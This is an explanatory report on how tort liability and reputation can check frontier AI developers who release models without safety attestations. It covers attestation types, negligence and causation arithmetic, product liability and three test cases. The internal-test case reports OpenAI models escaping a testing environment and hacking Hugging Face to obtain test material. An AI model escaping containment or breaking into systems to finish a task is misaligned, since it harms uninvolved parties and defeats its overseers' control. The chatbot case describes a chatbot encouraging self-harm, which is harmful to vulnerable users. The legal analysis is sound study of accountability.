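# Liability and Reputation as Checks on AI Developers That Release Frontier Models Without Safety Attestation

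## What a safety attestation is and who can hold a developer to account

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the current limit of capability. They release a model by offering it to outsiders through a paid service or by publishing the model itself. No general rule of American law requires them to get approval first. California and New York do require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the existing advance regulation "anemic". Until stronger rules arrive, Ramakrishnan expects most of the governing to fall to tort law, the part of civil law that holds people responsible for injuries they cause. Customers, staff and investors can also penalize a developer for a bad release by taking their business, labour or money elsewhere.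 How well these two pressures can substitute for a safety attestation depends partly on what counts as one. An attestation is a checked statement of safety, and much of what developers now publish falls short of that.

### Four questions to ask of an attestation

The term "attestation" comes from the trade in goods, where makers of products such as children's toys or radio transmitters have to show that a product meets a standard. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, gives the international definition of an attestation as a statement, based on a decision, that a product has demonstrably met specified requirements. Testing is a separate, earlier step. It yields only information, and someone must still decide whether that information satisfies the requirements and sign a statement that it does.

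An AI safety attestation is a statement by the developer or an independent body that a named model was tested for named risks and met a stated standard. It must be in a form that lets others check it and hold whoever made it to account. Its worth depends on who makes it, what it covers, who can check it and what happens if it is false.

A product's maker can attest to it in a supplier's declaration, or an independent body can do so, which is called certification. According to Carnahan and Phelps, a declaration is generally used where a failure would have mild consequences, where sellers of failing products face suitable penalties, or where someone can remove the products from the market. Frontier models fit these conditions poorly because a failure could do great harm, the penalties are unsettled, and nobody can recall a model that the developer has made available for download.

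It is easy to overestimate how much an attestation covers. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot: a buyer who knows that the cord meets a safety standard still doesn't know whether the heating element is safe. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains why this mistake is easier to make with AI. A developer runs many models at once, including internal ones and special builds for particular customers, so a good result for the best-behaved model may mislead people about the rest. Even a single model can become riskier after the company switches on a new tool or loosens a filter. Findings can also go out of date, a problem NIST raises in training slides on the subject with the question "What about assurances next week?" Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding about frontier AI can become misleading within days or weeks.

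Electropedia's *attestation* (2013), the entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's official vocabulary, includes a note that the assurance an attestation provides is not by itself a contractual or other legal guarantee. Any penalty for a false attestation has to come from a contract, a statute, or the general law on misleading statements.

Five kinds of document circulate in the AI industry or related industries, and they differ considerably on the four questions. A developer issues a system card with a model to describe the model's behaviour, risks and testing.

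| Document | Who makes it | What it covers | Who can check it | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer | One model, around the time of release | Any reader, as far as public access to the model allows | Possible claims for misleading statements; lost trust |
| Published safety framework | The developer | How the company plans to test and decide; no result for any model | Outsiders, where they can see the company's conduct | Much the same, plus any penalty in a statute |
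| Confidential report to a regulator | The developer | Whatever the law or agreement specifies | The regulator | An official penalty, if the law provides one |
| Outside evaluation | A separate company, non-profit or government institute | Usually the abilities and tendencies of one model | The evaluator, within the access it receives | Damage to the evaluator's name; the rest depends on the contract |
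| Formal certificate | An independent certifier | Conformity with a written standard | The body that accredits the certifier | Loss of the certificate, and of any market that demands one |

A safety framework is the easiest of these to mistake for an attestation. It sets out the method a company promises to follow, but the company can publish an excellent framework and still release a model without applying it. A system card is closer to an attestation because it covers a specific model, but Brundage and colleagues found the 2025 cards very uneven. Some mentioned outside testers without naming them, and many did not explain how the tests worked.

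Outside evaluation is often weaker than it sounds. As of December 2025, by the same account, most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, worked under confidential contracts, and depended on the developer's goodwill. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels so that readers can tell how thorough a check was. At the first level, an auditor spends a few weeks or months on one system, with access to several versions of it and limited inside information. They count among the earliest examples a review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. The second level takes months at least and adds interviews with staff, internal records, and a check that the audited model is the one the company deploys. The third and fourth levels are meant to catch a company that is deliberately deceiving its auditor, and nobody could yet carry them out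 when the paper appeared in January 2026.

The meaning of a certificate depends on what was certified. Carnahan and Phelps distinguish certificates for products from certificates for management systems, the procedures by which an organisation runs itself. A developer's information security certificate shows that it protects its computers in an orderly way, but not whether its model will help someone commit a burglary.

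### Untested, unpublished or untrue

A complaint that a developer released a model "without attestation" can refer to three situations, which the law treats differently.

The developer may never have tested for the risk that later caused the harm. A court would then have no results to examine and would ask whether a careful company would have run the test. Or the developer may have tested and kept the results private. Withholding them is not ordinarily a false statement, and they could help either side in a lawsuit, since they might show that the company looked hard and found nothing, or that it found the danger and released the model anyway. Finally, the developer may have published a false claim, such as that its model refuses all requests for help with cyberattacks. The claim itself can then be the legal wrong, and people who relied on it may have a complaint even if the testing was thorough.

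It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company did not test or tested and did not publish the results. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that this opacity makes it hard both to verify safety claims and to assign liability once harm occurs. Often the only way to find out whether a company tested is through a lawsuit, during discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. Ramakrishnan worries that developers will anticipate this. If test results can become evidence against a company, fear of liability gives it a reason to investigate less as well as publish less.

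Some statements also fall between silence and falsehood. A system card may report favourable findings accurately but soften or omit unfavourable ones, or a claim that was true at release may no longer be true after an update.

### What a developer can still correct after release

How a developer releases a model determines how much it can do about a danger it discovers later. Most frontier models are offered as a service. Users send requests to the developer's computers through a website or other software and receive answers, but they never hold the model's weights, the numbers that training produced and that determine how the model behaves. According to Ramakrishnan, the developer can therefore still watch for suspicious use, demand proof of identity or age, suspend accounts, and retrain the model. Ramakrishnan also notes that the UK's AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in the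 safeguards of every system it has tested. Even when these controls work, they can't undo harm that happened before the developer used them.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Once the weights are public, the developer permanently loses control over the model. A moderately skilled user can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples, and people may discover the most effective ways of drawing out a dangerous ability only after release. Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model far more closely than one behind a service, but the developer can't recall it if they find a problem. This complicates efforts to have attestation come before release.

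Structured release and staged release lie between the two. Structured release gives different users different degrees of access, while staged release admits one group after another. Anthropic gave a powerful recent model to selected parties, including organisations that look after critical infrastructure, before offering it more widely. A developer that finds a flaw at an early stage can stop the release from going further, but its control over users who already have access depends on whether they received a service or the weights.

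Internal deployment means running a model inside the company, before release or instead of it, mostly to speed up AI research. In principle, the developer can correct any problem because it can switch the model off. But Brundage and colleagues say internal models may have wider permissions than the public product, and Kierans and colleagues point out that outside regulators may not see these models at all. Theft can also remove the distinction between a closed model and an open one, because the developer's safeguards no longer bind whoever holds a stolen copy of the weights.

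An attestation can also become outdated under either release route. When a model is offered as a service, the developer can change the model or its filters after the tests, so that users use a version the testers never saw. A downloaded file stays the same, but other people make altered copies that the original tests do not cover.

### The elements of a civil claim

In a civil case, a person or organisation, called the claimant ("plaintiff" in American courts), sues a defendant over some harm. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), tort law aims to compensate the injured, deter excessive risk and put wrongs right. The most general form of tort is negligence, liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and carelessly breached it, and that the breach caused an injury of a kind the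 law recognises. Under strict liability, which applies to a few activities, such as blasting with dynamite, and in part to the sale of defective products, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness.

The claimant has to prove that these things are more likely than not to be true, a standard called the balance of probabilities or, in the United States, a preponderance of the evidence. This standard is much lower than the one in a criminal trial, but it is still hard to meet when the claimant's evidence is on the defendant's servers. A claimant who succeeds usually receives damages, a sum of money to make good the loss. A court may also grant an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. A fine differs from both because a public authority seeks it and the money does not go to the victim.

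A missing attestation does not by itself give anyone a tort claim. Someone must suffer harm, or at least face a specific threat of it, and the missing document then matters as evidence of how the developer behaved. Lawyers call liability an *ex post* control because it acts after the event, although the prospect of paying damages may change a company's conduct well beforehand. A court can sometimes grant an injunction earlier, but it will rarely do so because of a general fear that an unattested model might hurt somebody. An *ex ante* control acts before any harm. A structurally enforceable rule (a licence, an approval or a penalty for not reporting) is of this kind because an authority can enforce it without waiting for an injury or a public outcry.

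Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* names the cloud provider, the business that customised the model and the user who gave it a task as others who might share responsibility with the developer. Injured people can sue, and state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the American states, can enforce consumer-protection law on the public's behalf.

### Three test cases

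Three invented cases will serve to try out each legal theory in turn. In all of them the developer made no safety attestation.

In the user case, a developer offers a chatbot to the public through its own service. A user in distress confides in the chatbot, it encourages self-harm, and the user suffers serious injuries. The closest real lawsuit, which AI Frontiers describes, followed the February 2024 suicide of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had become deeply attached to a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google for negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices, among other claims. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case, which allowed it to proceed without deciding who was at fault. News of a settlement came in January 2026, so the case will not produce a verdict on what the companies should have done.

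In the misuse case, a criminal uses a released model to break into a hospital's network and disable its computers, which delays treatment and injures patients. The patients never dealt with the developer, and a deliberate crime comes between its decision to release the model and their injuries. It will matter whether the criminal used the model through a service, where the developer might have noticed, or downloaded the weights. Ramakrishnan cites a February 2026 press report of a hacker who used Anthropic's model Claude to steal sensitive Mexican data. That case also involved a crime, but not bodily harm.

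In the internal-test case, a developer is still testing a model when it gets onto the internet and damages the computer systems of an unconnected company. Nobody has bought or licensed anything. Attestations usually accompany a release, so even a diligent developer might not have one yet. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal deployment as well as public products. Something close to this case happened in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped a closed testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the models had identified Hugging Face as a likely source of material they needed to complete the test. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have since asked OpenAI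 to preserve its documents about the incident.

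## Negligence in releasing an untested model

A person harmed by a model released without a safety attestation would most likely sue for negligence. Ramakrishnan describes negligence as the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. The claimant must prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and damage. The missing attestation is relevant mainly to breach and causation. It has little relevance to duty, which a developer owes with or without an attestation, and none to damage.

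### The duty to take care

Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to take reasonable care, even without a contract. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that a company owes this duty to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a 2025 AI bill cites a similar rule from the state's Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill".

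Ramakrishnan defends negligence largely because it can cover harms that product liability may not. Product liability generally depends on a sale or other commercial distribution, so it can miss harm from a model that a company only runs internally, from stolen weights, or from a copy given to an untrustworthy tester. Suppose a developer keeps a model off the market but uses it to sell subscriptions to other chatbots on online message boards, where it encourages a delusional reader to attack his brother. Nobody has bought the model, but the developer still had to take care over a danger it could foresee. For stolen weights, Ramakrishnan cites a 2008 Florida Supreme Court decision that those who keep anthrax must guard against someone stealing it to kill.

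Courts may make an exception and rule that the defendant owed no duty when they think lawsuits over an ordinary activity would do more harm than good. Such a ruling ends the case before a jury hears about the defendant's conduct. Car dealers, for example, have no duty to check that their customers hold driving licences. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) suggests that some courts might rule the same way when a free AI service injures distant victims whom the developer could not have foreseen at release.

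### How much testing is enough

A failure to test helps the claimant most in proving breach. The jury must decide whether a reasonably careful developer would have done something that this one did not. The usual considerations, as listed by the AI governance organisation Fathom, are how likely the harm was, how severe it would be, and how burdensome further precautions would have been. The American judge Learned Hand expressed them as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under the Hand formula, a defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so P is better read as the amount by which the precaution would have lowered the probability of harm.

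Suppose that independent testing of a model costs $15 million, and that without testing the model has a 0.5% chance of doing $10 billion of harm. If testing would cut that chance to 0.2%, it would reduce expected harm by $30 million (0.3% of $10 billion), which is twice its cost, so skipping it is negligent. If testing would cut the chance only to 0.3%, it would reduce expected harm by $20 million, and skipping it is still negligent. The developer could reasonably skip testing only if it would leave the chance at 0.35% or more, because the reduction in expected harm would then be no greater than the cost of testing.

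Juries rarely do this arithmetic. Under California's standard instruction, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. But the formula helps show why releasing a model without a signed safety statement is not in itself a breach. The precaution is the testing, and whatever the developer would have fixed or held back because of the results. A developer that tested thoroughly in private has taken that precaution, though it may struggle to convince a jury with records that no outsider has checked. Hiring independent testers is a further precaution to the extent that they would have caught something the company's own staff missed.

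The probabilities are much harder to know than the cost. A claimant who says that a test would have cut the risk from 0.5% to 0.2% needs evidence for both figures, and the developer may never have produced any. Fathom also worries about hindsight, since a jury without technical training may have to decide, years later, which evaluations a company should have chosen in a young and messy field. The standard of care offers developers some protection. According to Choi, a court would expect a developer to know the techniques in common use, but not to apply research that is not yet well established in practice.

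### Industry custom and safety statutes

Van der Merwe and colleagues say that courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. If most frontier developers hire outside testers before a release, a developer that doesn't will have to explain why.

A developer that does follow the custom may still be negligent, because the whole industry may be careless. The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), also decided by Learned Hand. Two tugs lost their barges in a storm after setting out without working radio receivers, which would have picked up the weather warnings. According to Kierans and colleagues, tugs commonly went without a receiver, but the court still found a breach because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo. By the same reasoning, frontier developers could not defend a lack of independent testing merely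 by showing that none of their competitors paid for it either.

Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary AI standards, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, already have some legal force. Choi is more doubtful about the framework. It lists broad values such as safety, fairness and privacy, but leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to "human judgment" and acknowledges that experts do not agree on how to measure those values. A claimant would find it hard to prove that a developer fell below a standard that sets no minimum acceptable result. A standard that named particular tests and acceptable results would be far more useful in court, to claimants and to developers that had met it.

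Violating a safety statute can prove breach more directly. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a court treats the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of carelessness if the legislature meant the statute to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm that occurred. For example, a driver who ran a red light and hit someone usually can't argue that running it was reasonable.

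The doctrine does little to help a plaintiff suing a developer that merely released a model without an attestation, because no general American rule requires one. A developer that failed to publish the safety framework required by California's and New York's statutes would have broken the law, and the victim of a large AI-assisted cyberattack could argue that the legislature had such attacks in mind. The user in the chatbot case would have more trouble making that argument, because these statutes are mainly about catastrophes. Either claimant would still have to show that compliance would have prevented the injury, and publishing a framework might not have changed how the company tested the model.

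Complying with a statute is not a complete defence unless the legislature makes it one. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe compliance as generally necessary but not sufficient for a company to avoid liability.

### Judging developers as professionals

Choi considers an alternative in which courts would treat AI developers more like doctors and lawyers. Malpractice is a form of negligence in which courts hold professionals to customary care, so they are liable only if they depart from an established practice in their field. Where the field is divided, professionals can avoid liability by following a respectable minority school. A doctor who practises a recognised form of alternative medicine is not negligent merely because most doctors disapprove of it.

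Choi thinks a customary care standard may suit AI because methods change quickly and courts could struggle to set one standard of reasonable care for very different companies and uses. After decades of argument, software developers still disagree about which practices are reasonable, and there is little evidence that any approach is plainly safer. Under customary care, experts would have to explain the industry's practices in court, which would make those practices more public. Courts could still condemn obviously unacceptable practices, even without expert evidence.

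For an untested model, however, this standard could remove much of the protection offered by *The T.J. Hooper*. If a recognised group of developers relied on in-house testing alone, a company could do the same and escape liability, even if independent testing was cheap and effective. The problem is worse at the frontier, where a handful of companies make the most powerful models, so a court would judge a defendant largely by its own customs and those of its rivals. Choi sees some reasons to expect developers to agree on practices, including their small number and similar methods. If they agree on good ones, ordinary reasonable care also becomes easier to apply, which reduces the need for a special standard.

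Choi is less supportive of a stricter standard, the "utmost care" that innkeepers and transport companies owe their customers. Reasonable care in building AI is already hard to define, so it is hard to say what a higher degree of care would add.

### Whether the test would have prevented the harm

A careless developer isn't liable unless its carelessness, and not just its model, caused the injury. The claimant must show that the injury probably would not have happened without the breach (but-for causation). If the breach is a failure to test, this means showing that testing would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed it, added a safeguard or held the model back. If the complaint is that the developer tested but did not publish an attestation, the claimant must show that someone would have read it and acted differently. That will be hard for a claimant with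 no connection to the developer, such as a hospital patient.

A developer can be negligent and still win, because the claimant must prove causation on the balance of probabilities. This requires a more than 50% chance that testing would have averted the disaster. On the earlier figures, a 0.5% risk means that five in 1,000 such releases end in disaster. If testing would have cut the risk to 0.2%, it would have averted three of those five, so the chance is 60% and the claimant can prove causation. If testing would have cut the risk only to 0.3%, it would have averted two of the five, so the chance is 40% and the claim fails.

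| | Testing cuts risk from 0.5% to 0.2% | Testing cuts risk from 0.5% to 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of testing | $15 million | $15 million |
| Expected harm avoided | $30 million | $20 million |
| Is skipping it negligent? | Yes | Yes |
| Chance that testing would have averted the harm | 60% | 40% |
| Result | Developer pays for the whole harm | Claimant fails on causation |

On these figures, a developer that skips testing is negligent but pays nothing if testing would have left the risk between 0.25% and 0.35%. Negligence law gives it no financial reason to test in that range, even though testing is worth more than it costs. If testing would have left the risk below 0.25%, the developer owes the full $10 billion in damages, with no discount for the chance that the harm would have happened anyway.

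Real evidence will be much less exact. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who favours strict liability for frontier AI, argues that the opacity of AI models may make it hard to connect a missing test with a particular injury. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed the rules of proof when they would otherwise defeat a whole category of deserving claimants. If a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, for example, courts may presume that the user would have heeded the warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a patient died after doctors prescribed an excessive dose of a drug. The court reasoned that if an act is wrongful because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that accident happens, a jury may find that the act caused it. In another case, a ship's captain refused to turn back for a sailor who had last been seen more than five hours before anyone missed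 him. The shipowner had to pay in full, although nobody could show that a search would have saved the sailor.

These decisions would give the claimant in the 40% example only limited help. They are most useful when there is little evidence on causation, and a judge who had a reliable estimate of 40% might still feel bound to dismiss the claim. But a developer that never ran the test would struggle to produce such an estimate. Ramakrishnan also observes that juries usually decide breach and causation in a single verdict, so strong evidence of carelessness tends to make up for weaker evidence of causation.

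### Injuries that negligence law leaves out

Negligence requires an injury, so a developer that releases an untested model is not liable under it if, by luck, the model causes none. Choi gives the example of a driver who runs a red light without hurting anyone, who may get a traffic ticket but will not owe damages.

Negligence law mainly protects people against bodily injury and property damage, and covers lost wages or medical bills that result from them. Claimants usually can't recover for purely economic loss, meaning money lost without any injury or property damage. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money by relying on an inaccurate report that accountants had carelessly prepared on a client. The lender could not recover from the accountants for negligence because it had no special relationship with them. Claimants can recover for emotional harm alone only in narrow circumstances,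 such as seeing a close relative killed.

Ramakrishnan calls the result a "remedial black hole". If a carelessly tested AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the developer has caused only economic loss, and there may be nobody else who is liable for the fraud. If a chatbot subjects a child to sexualised conversations that cause severe distress but no physical injury, the child may have no negligence claim. A human who did these things on purpose could be sued for an intentional tort, but the developer did not intend them and the model is not a legal person.

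A general duty to avoid causing economic or emotional harm would be too broad. It might have let users sue if they grieved when OpenAI withdrew a model to which they had become attached. Ramakrishnan proposes a duty to take care not to release models whose behaviour would be an intentional tort or a crime if a human did it. He argues partly that several developers have promised governments to guard against such behaviour and should not be able to deny responsibility later. On this argument, public safety commitments could help establish a duty, which an attestation does not normally do. He also cites a 2023 decision in which New York's highest court allowed a negligence claim against an investment bank over an employee's fraud, because the bank knew or should have known that the employee might commit it. Courts would have to choose to extend this reasoning considerably to apply it to releasing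 a model rather than supervising an employee.

### When bad behaviour is evidence of carelessness

A claimant may have a good case on breach but lack the money or expertise to prove it. Ramakrishnan proposes that a plain malfunction should be enough to put the issue before a jury. If a chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide, for instance, the jury could infer carelessness from what the model did, and the claimant would not have to identify the test that the developer skipped or call an expert to explain it.

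The idea extends *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a rule that lets juries infer negligence from accidents that don't ordinarily happen without it. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts could recognise a malfunction by asking whether the behaviour would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human had done it, or whether it broke a clear expectation of safety. In the milder version of the proposal, the jury may find a breach but does not have to. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

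Part of the case for the proposal is that suitable expert witnesses may be hard to find. Much of the knowledge needed to judge a frontier developer's testing is inside the frontier companies. Many outside testers used to work for those companies, may still own shares in them, and depend on them for access to models. A claimant could obtain all the relevant documents and still find no suitable expert willing to explain them to a jury.

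One drawback is that claimants would have less reason to investigate. Legal scholars have argued that negligence suits are valuable partly because claimants uncover dangerous corporate conduct. Ramakrishnan thinks this incentive would survive, since proof of serious wrongdoing can lead to punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish the defendant. The early chatbot injury suits already include detailed allegations of rushed testing, and OpenAI has answered one of them by pointing to its published safety scorecard.

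If courts adopted the stronger version, a thorough and independently checked test record would become much more valuable to a developer as the natural way to prove reasonable care. Neither version would settle whether the developer's negligence caused the harm, or help victims of misuse much, since in those cases the model may have worked exactly as its user wanted.

### Can the decision to release be negligent?

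The carelessness alleged so far has been a failure to take some precaution, such as a test. But a developer might take every known precaution and still release a dangerous model. Weil believes negligence law can't deal with this situation.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagreed with van der Merwe and colleagues, who see tort law as a supplement to regulation. The objection to negligence, which Ramakrishnan reports from a 2026 manuscript, is that courts examine how carefully someone does an activity, not whether they should do it at all. For example, a lorry driver who takes a long route for the scenery exposes more pedestrians to danger, but hardly any court would call the choice of route negligent if they drive carefully. Similarly, Weil argues that if a model causes harm through behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, there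 is no reasonable precaution that a court could say the developer should have taken.

Ramakrishnan answers that the court can say the developer should not have released the model. One can call a dangerous release carelessness in developing AI just as naturally as too much of a risky activity. Courts have found, or been willing to find, that some things are too dangerous to do at all. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), about a woman struck by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that if cricket could not be played on a ground without substantial risk, it should not be played there.

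As for the lorry driver, Ramakrishnan argues that society accepts the ordinary risks of driving, including some that are hard to justify, but has not accepted the release of AI systems that might do serious and unpredictable harm. A developer that told a jury it had no way to control the danger would risk punitive damages. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had tried this defence. Developers have all claimed that they took reasonable precautions.

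Ramakrishnan's argument about what courts can do is stronger, but Weil's concern remains in practice. *Lance* was about a drug that nobody should take, whereas a dangerous frontier model may be very useful to most of its users. If the proposed precaution is withholding the model, the burden in the Hand formula includes all the benefits that people would lose. In the earlier example, testing that cuts the risk to 0.2% leaves an expected harm of $20 million, and the benefits of a successful frontier model could easily exceed that. A claimant challenging the release itself would need evidence of a much greater risk, while one challenging the failure to test need only show that testing would have avoided more than $15 million in expected harm. Judges may also stop a claim against the release itself before it reaches a jury. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American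 law, says that they may consider a no-duty ruling when the claim is that merely making a product was negligent.

### Misuse by criminals

Developers have a stronger defence when a criminal uses the model to cause the injury. Defendants normally have no duty to stop other people from committing crimes, although Choi notes an exception for those who actively increased the danger. Even where a duty exists, a deliberate crime may break the legal chain of causation. Van der Merwe and colleagues say the modern tendency is to treat the chain as broken only if the defendant could not have foreseen the misuse.

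Frontier developers will find it hard to argue that misuse is unforeseeable, since many of them publicly warn about it and describe how they test for it. A company gains little by publishing nothing, because a court can look at the warnings of other companies and researchers. But foreseeability is a flexible idea, and some courts may use it to reject claims they consider unfair. Others may reject them openly on policy grounds, as some have done with claims against gun manufacturers whose products criminals used in foreseeable ways. States have disagreed about the gun cases, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect they could disagree about AI too.

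Some limits on liability are sensible. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner uses those skills to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. Few people would blame the developer for providing good lessons. He also thinks it may sometimes be right to publish the weights of a model that can find security flaws, if defenders would gain more from it than attackers. But he rejects the view of some in the industry that the developer of a general-purpose model should never be liable for misuse. Negligence law lets courts distinguish ordinary useful abilities from dangerous ones that the developer released without testing or safeguards.

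The claimant must also show that this model made a difference. A developer that provides a model as a service may have logs of the criminal's requests. If the criminal downloaded the weights, there may be no such record, and Ramakrishnan points out that the causation requirement can therefore give developers an advantage for choosing the riskier form of release. Juries can partly correct for this by treating an unjustified choice of open weights as a breach. Choi thinks the original developer has a better argument that the harm was unforeseeable if someone else has retrained the model to behave very differently.

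### California's rule on autonomous AI

California's AB 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a defence, that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*.

AB 316 removes a defense but does not make developers automatically liable. The claimant must still prove negligence, and under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, developers may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Even without AB 316, Choi was not persuaded that the model is an independent actor that breaks the chain of causation, because a developer that releases an unpredictable system without proper controls is likely to be directly responsible for the results.

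AB 316 still allows a developer to make a similar argument, that it could not have foreseen what the model did. The outcome may depend on how broadly a court describes the event. Nobody can predict the exact steps an AI agent will take, but it is easy to foresee that some agents will pursue their goals in harmful ways. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that the broader description can help establish a duty of care, but argues that it doesn't settle how to divide the blame between the developer and the user. Yao proposes that courts do this by studying the interaction log to find where the system departed from what the user had authorised.

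### Negligence in the three test cases

The user case is the strongest of the three. Negligence law covers the user's physical injuries, and developers already know that chatbots can encourage self-harm. Fathom reports that the judge in the Garcia case let the negligence claim proceed on the allegation that the chatbot's makers knew of its dangers and created a foreseeable risk by releasing it. Some developers have committed to testing for mental health risks, so one that ran no such test would look careless by the industry's own standards. Under Ramakrishnan's proposal, the encouragement alone would get the question of breach to a jury. The main dispute would probably be over causation, because the user was already in distress. The conversation log would help, but a jury would have to decide whether the user would have come to harm without the chatbot, and whether testing would have led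 the developer to fix the chatbot. The developer might also invoke Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for other people's content, though Choi reports substantial doubt that it covers text a model generates.

The patients in the misuse case have also suffered physical harm, but almost every other part of their claim is difficult to establish. They must persuade the court to recognise a duty to protect them from a criminal, and then show that the developer should have tested the model's hacking abilities or restricted access to them. If the criminal could have carried out the same attack with another company's model, the developer's carelessness may have made no difference. The patients' chances are better if the model was available as a service, its logs recorded the attack as it developed, and the developer had no system for detecting it. If the criminal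 downloaded the weights and left no record, the patients may never learn which model was used.

The internal-test case depends very little on attestation, since the developer had not decided to release anything. The relevant precautions are a secure testing environment, limits on what the model can access, and staff who monitor what it does. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a similar case in which researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes and damages millions of machines. They think it plausible that the company would be liable under existing law. Causation is also simpler than in the other cases if the claimant can show that a properly secured environment would have contained the model. In California, the developer could not argue in its defense that the model escaped autonomously.

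The greater uncertainty is whether the other company suffered damage that negligence law recognises. If the model disabled machines or destroyed data, the company can argue that it suffered property damage. If the model only broke in and viewed data, the company may have spent heavily on investigating the intrusion and securing its systems without suffering any recognised damage. Ramakrishnan discusses a similar intrusion into a database and concludes that a court would have to create a new duty, perhaps borrowing from the federal computer crime statute, before the victim could recover those costs.

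## Product liability for a defective model

A negligence claimant must show what a careful developer would have done differently. A product liability claimant avoids part of that work by showing instead that what the developer supplied was defective. Lawyers often call this strict liability, but Ramakrishnan notes that several of its main tests are close to negligence in substance. Product liability therefore helps an injured user less than the word "strict" implies, and the user must first persuade a court that an AI model is a product.

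### Product or service

A company that sells a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care, whereas someone who provides a service, such as an accountant or a doctor, is usually liable only if they were careless. A developer therefore has good reason to describe its chatbot as a service. Product liability also extends to every business in the chain of distribution, including retailers and component makers. If a company built a companion app on another developer's model, both companies could be liable.

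Much of the doubt about whether product liability covers chatbots arises because their output is words. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after using an encyclopedia to pick wild mushrooms, which they then ate. A federal appeals court held that product liability did not cover the ideas in the book. But the judges distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software might also be a product if it failed to produce the result it was designed for. A chatbot resembles the encyclopedia because the harm comes from what it writes, but it also resembles the software because the developer's design choices affect how it responds to someone in distress.

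American courts disagree about whether apps and social media platforms are products. According to Ramakrishnan, a Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that the ride-hailing app Lyft is a product. In 2023 a federal judge in California held that some design features of social media platforms are products or parts of products. The same year a California state judge held that such platforms are not products under the state's law, but allowed the negligence claims against them to continue. Both California rulings came from trial courts, so neither binds the judge now handling most of the lawsuits over ChatGPT.

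### Kinds of defect

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its maker's design, like a car that leaves the factory with a cracked brake disc. A design defect is a flaw in the whole product line, and courts use two tests to identify one.

The risk-utility test compares the dangers of a design with its benefits. Under the California jury instruction that Ramakrishnan reproduces, the claimant must prove that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The defendant then loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider the gravity and likelihood of the harm, and the feasibility, cost and drawbacks of a safer design. In many other states the burden stays with the claimant, who must identify a reasonable alternative design.

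Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Some states use only one of the tests, while California allows either.

Finally, a product can be defective because its maker failed to warn of a danger that it knew about or should have known about.

| Claim | What the claimant must show | How missing tests can help |
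|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect | The model departed from the developer's own design | Rarely; a test might have caught a faulty build |
| Design defect (risk-utility) | The risks outweigh the benefits, often because a safer design was feasible | They suggest that the developer overlooked a safer design, and leave it with less evidence to defend its own |
| Design defect (consumer expectations) | The model was less safe than ordinary users expect | Very little, since the model's behaviour decides the question |
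| Failure to warn | The developer knew or should have known of the danger and gave no adequate warning | A reasonable test would have revealed the danger |

Many American courts refuse to treat a failure to test as a defect in its own right. A model may be safe or dangerous whether or not it was tested. A claimant can still use the missing tests as evidence for one of the recognised claims.

They help most with failure-to-warn claims, because a developer cannot plead ignorance of a danger that a reasonable test would have revealed. The weakness of such a claim is that a user in a suicidal crisis might have ignored a warning, although some courts presume that people heed warnings.

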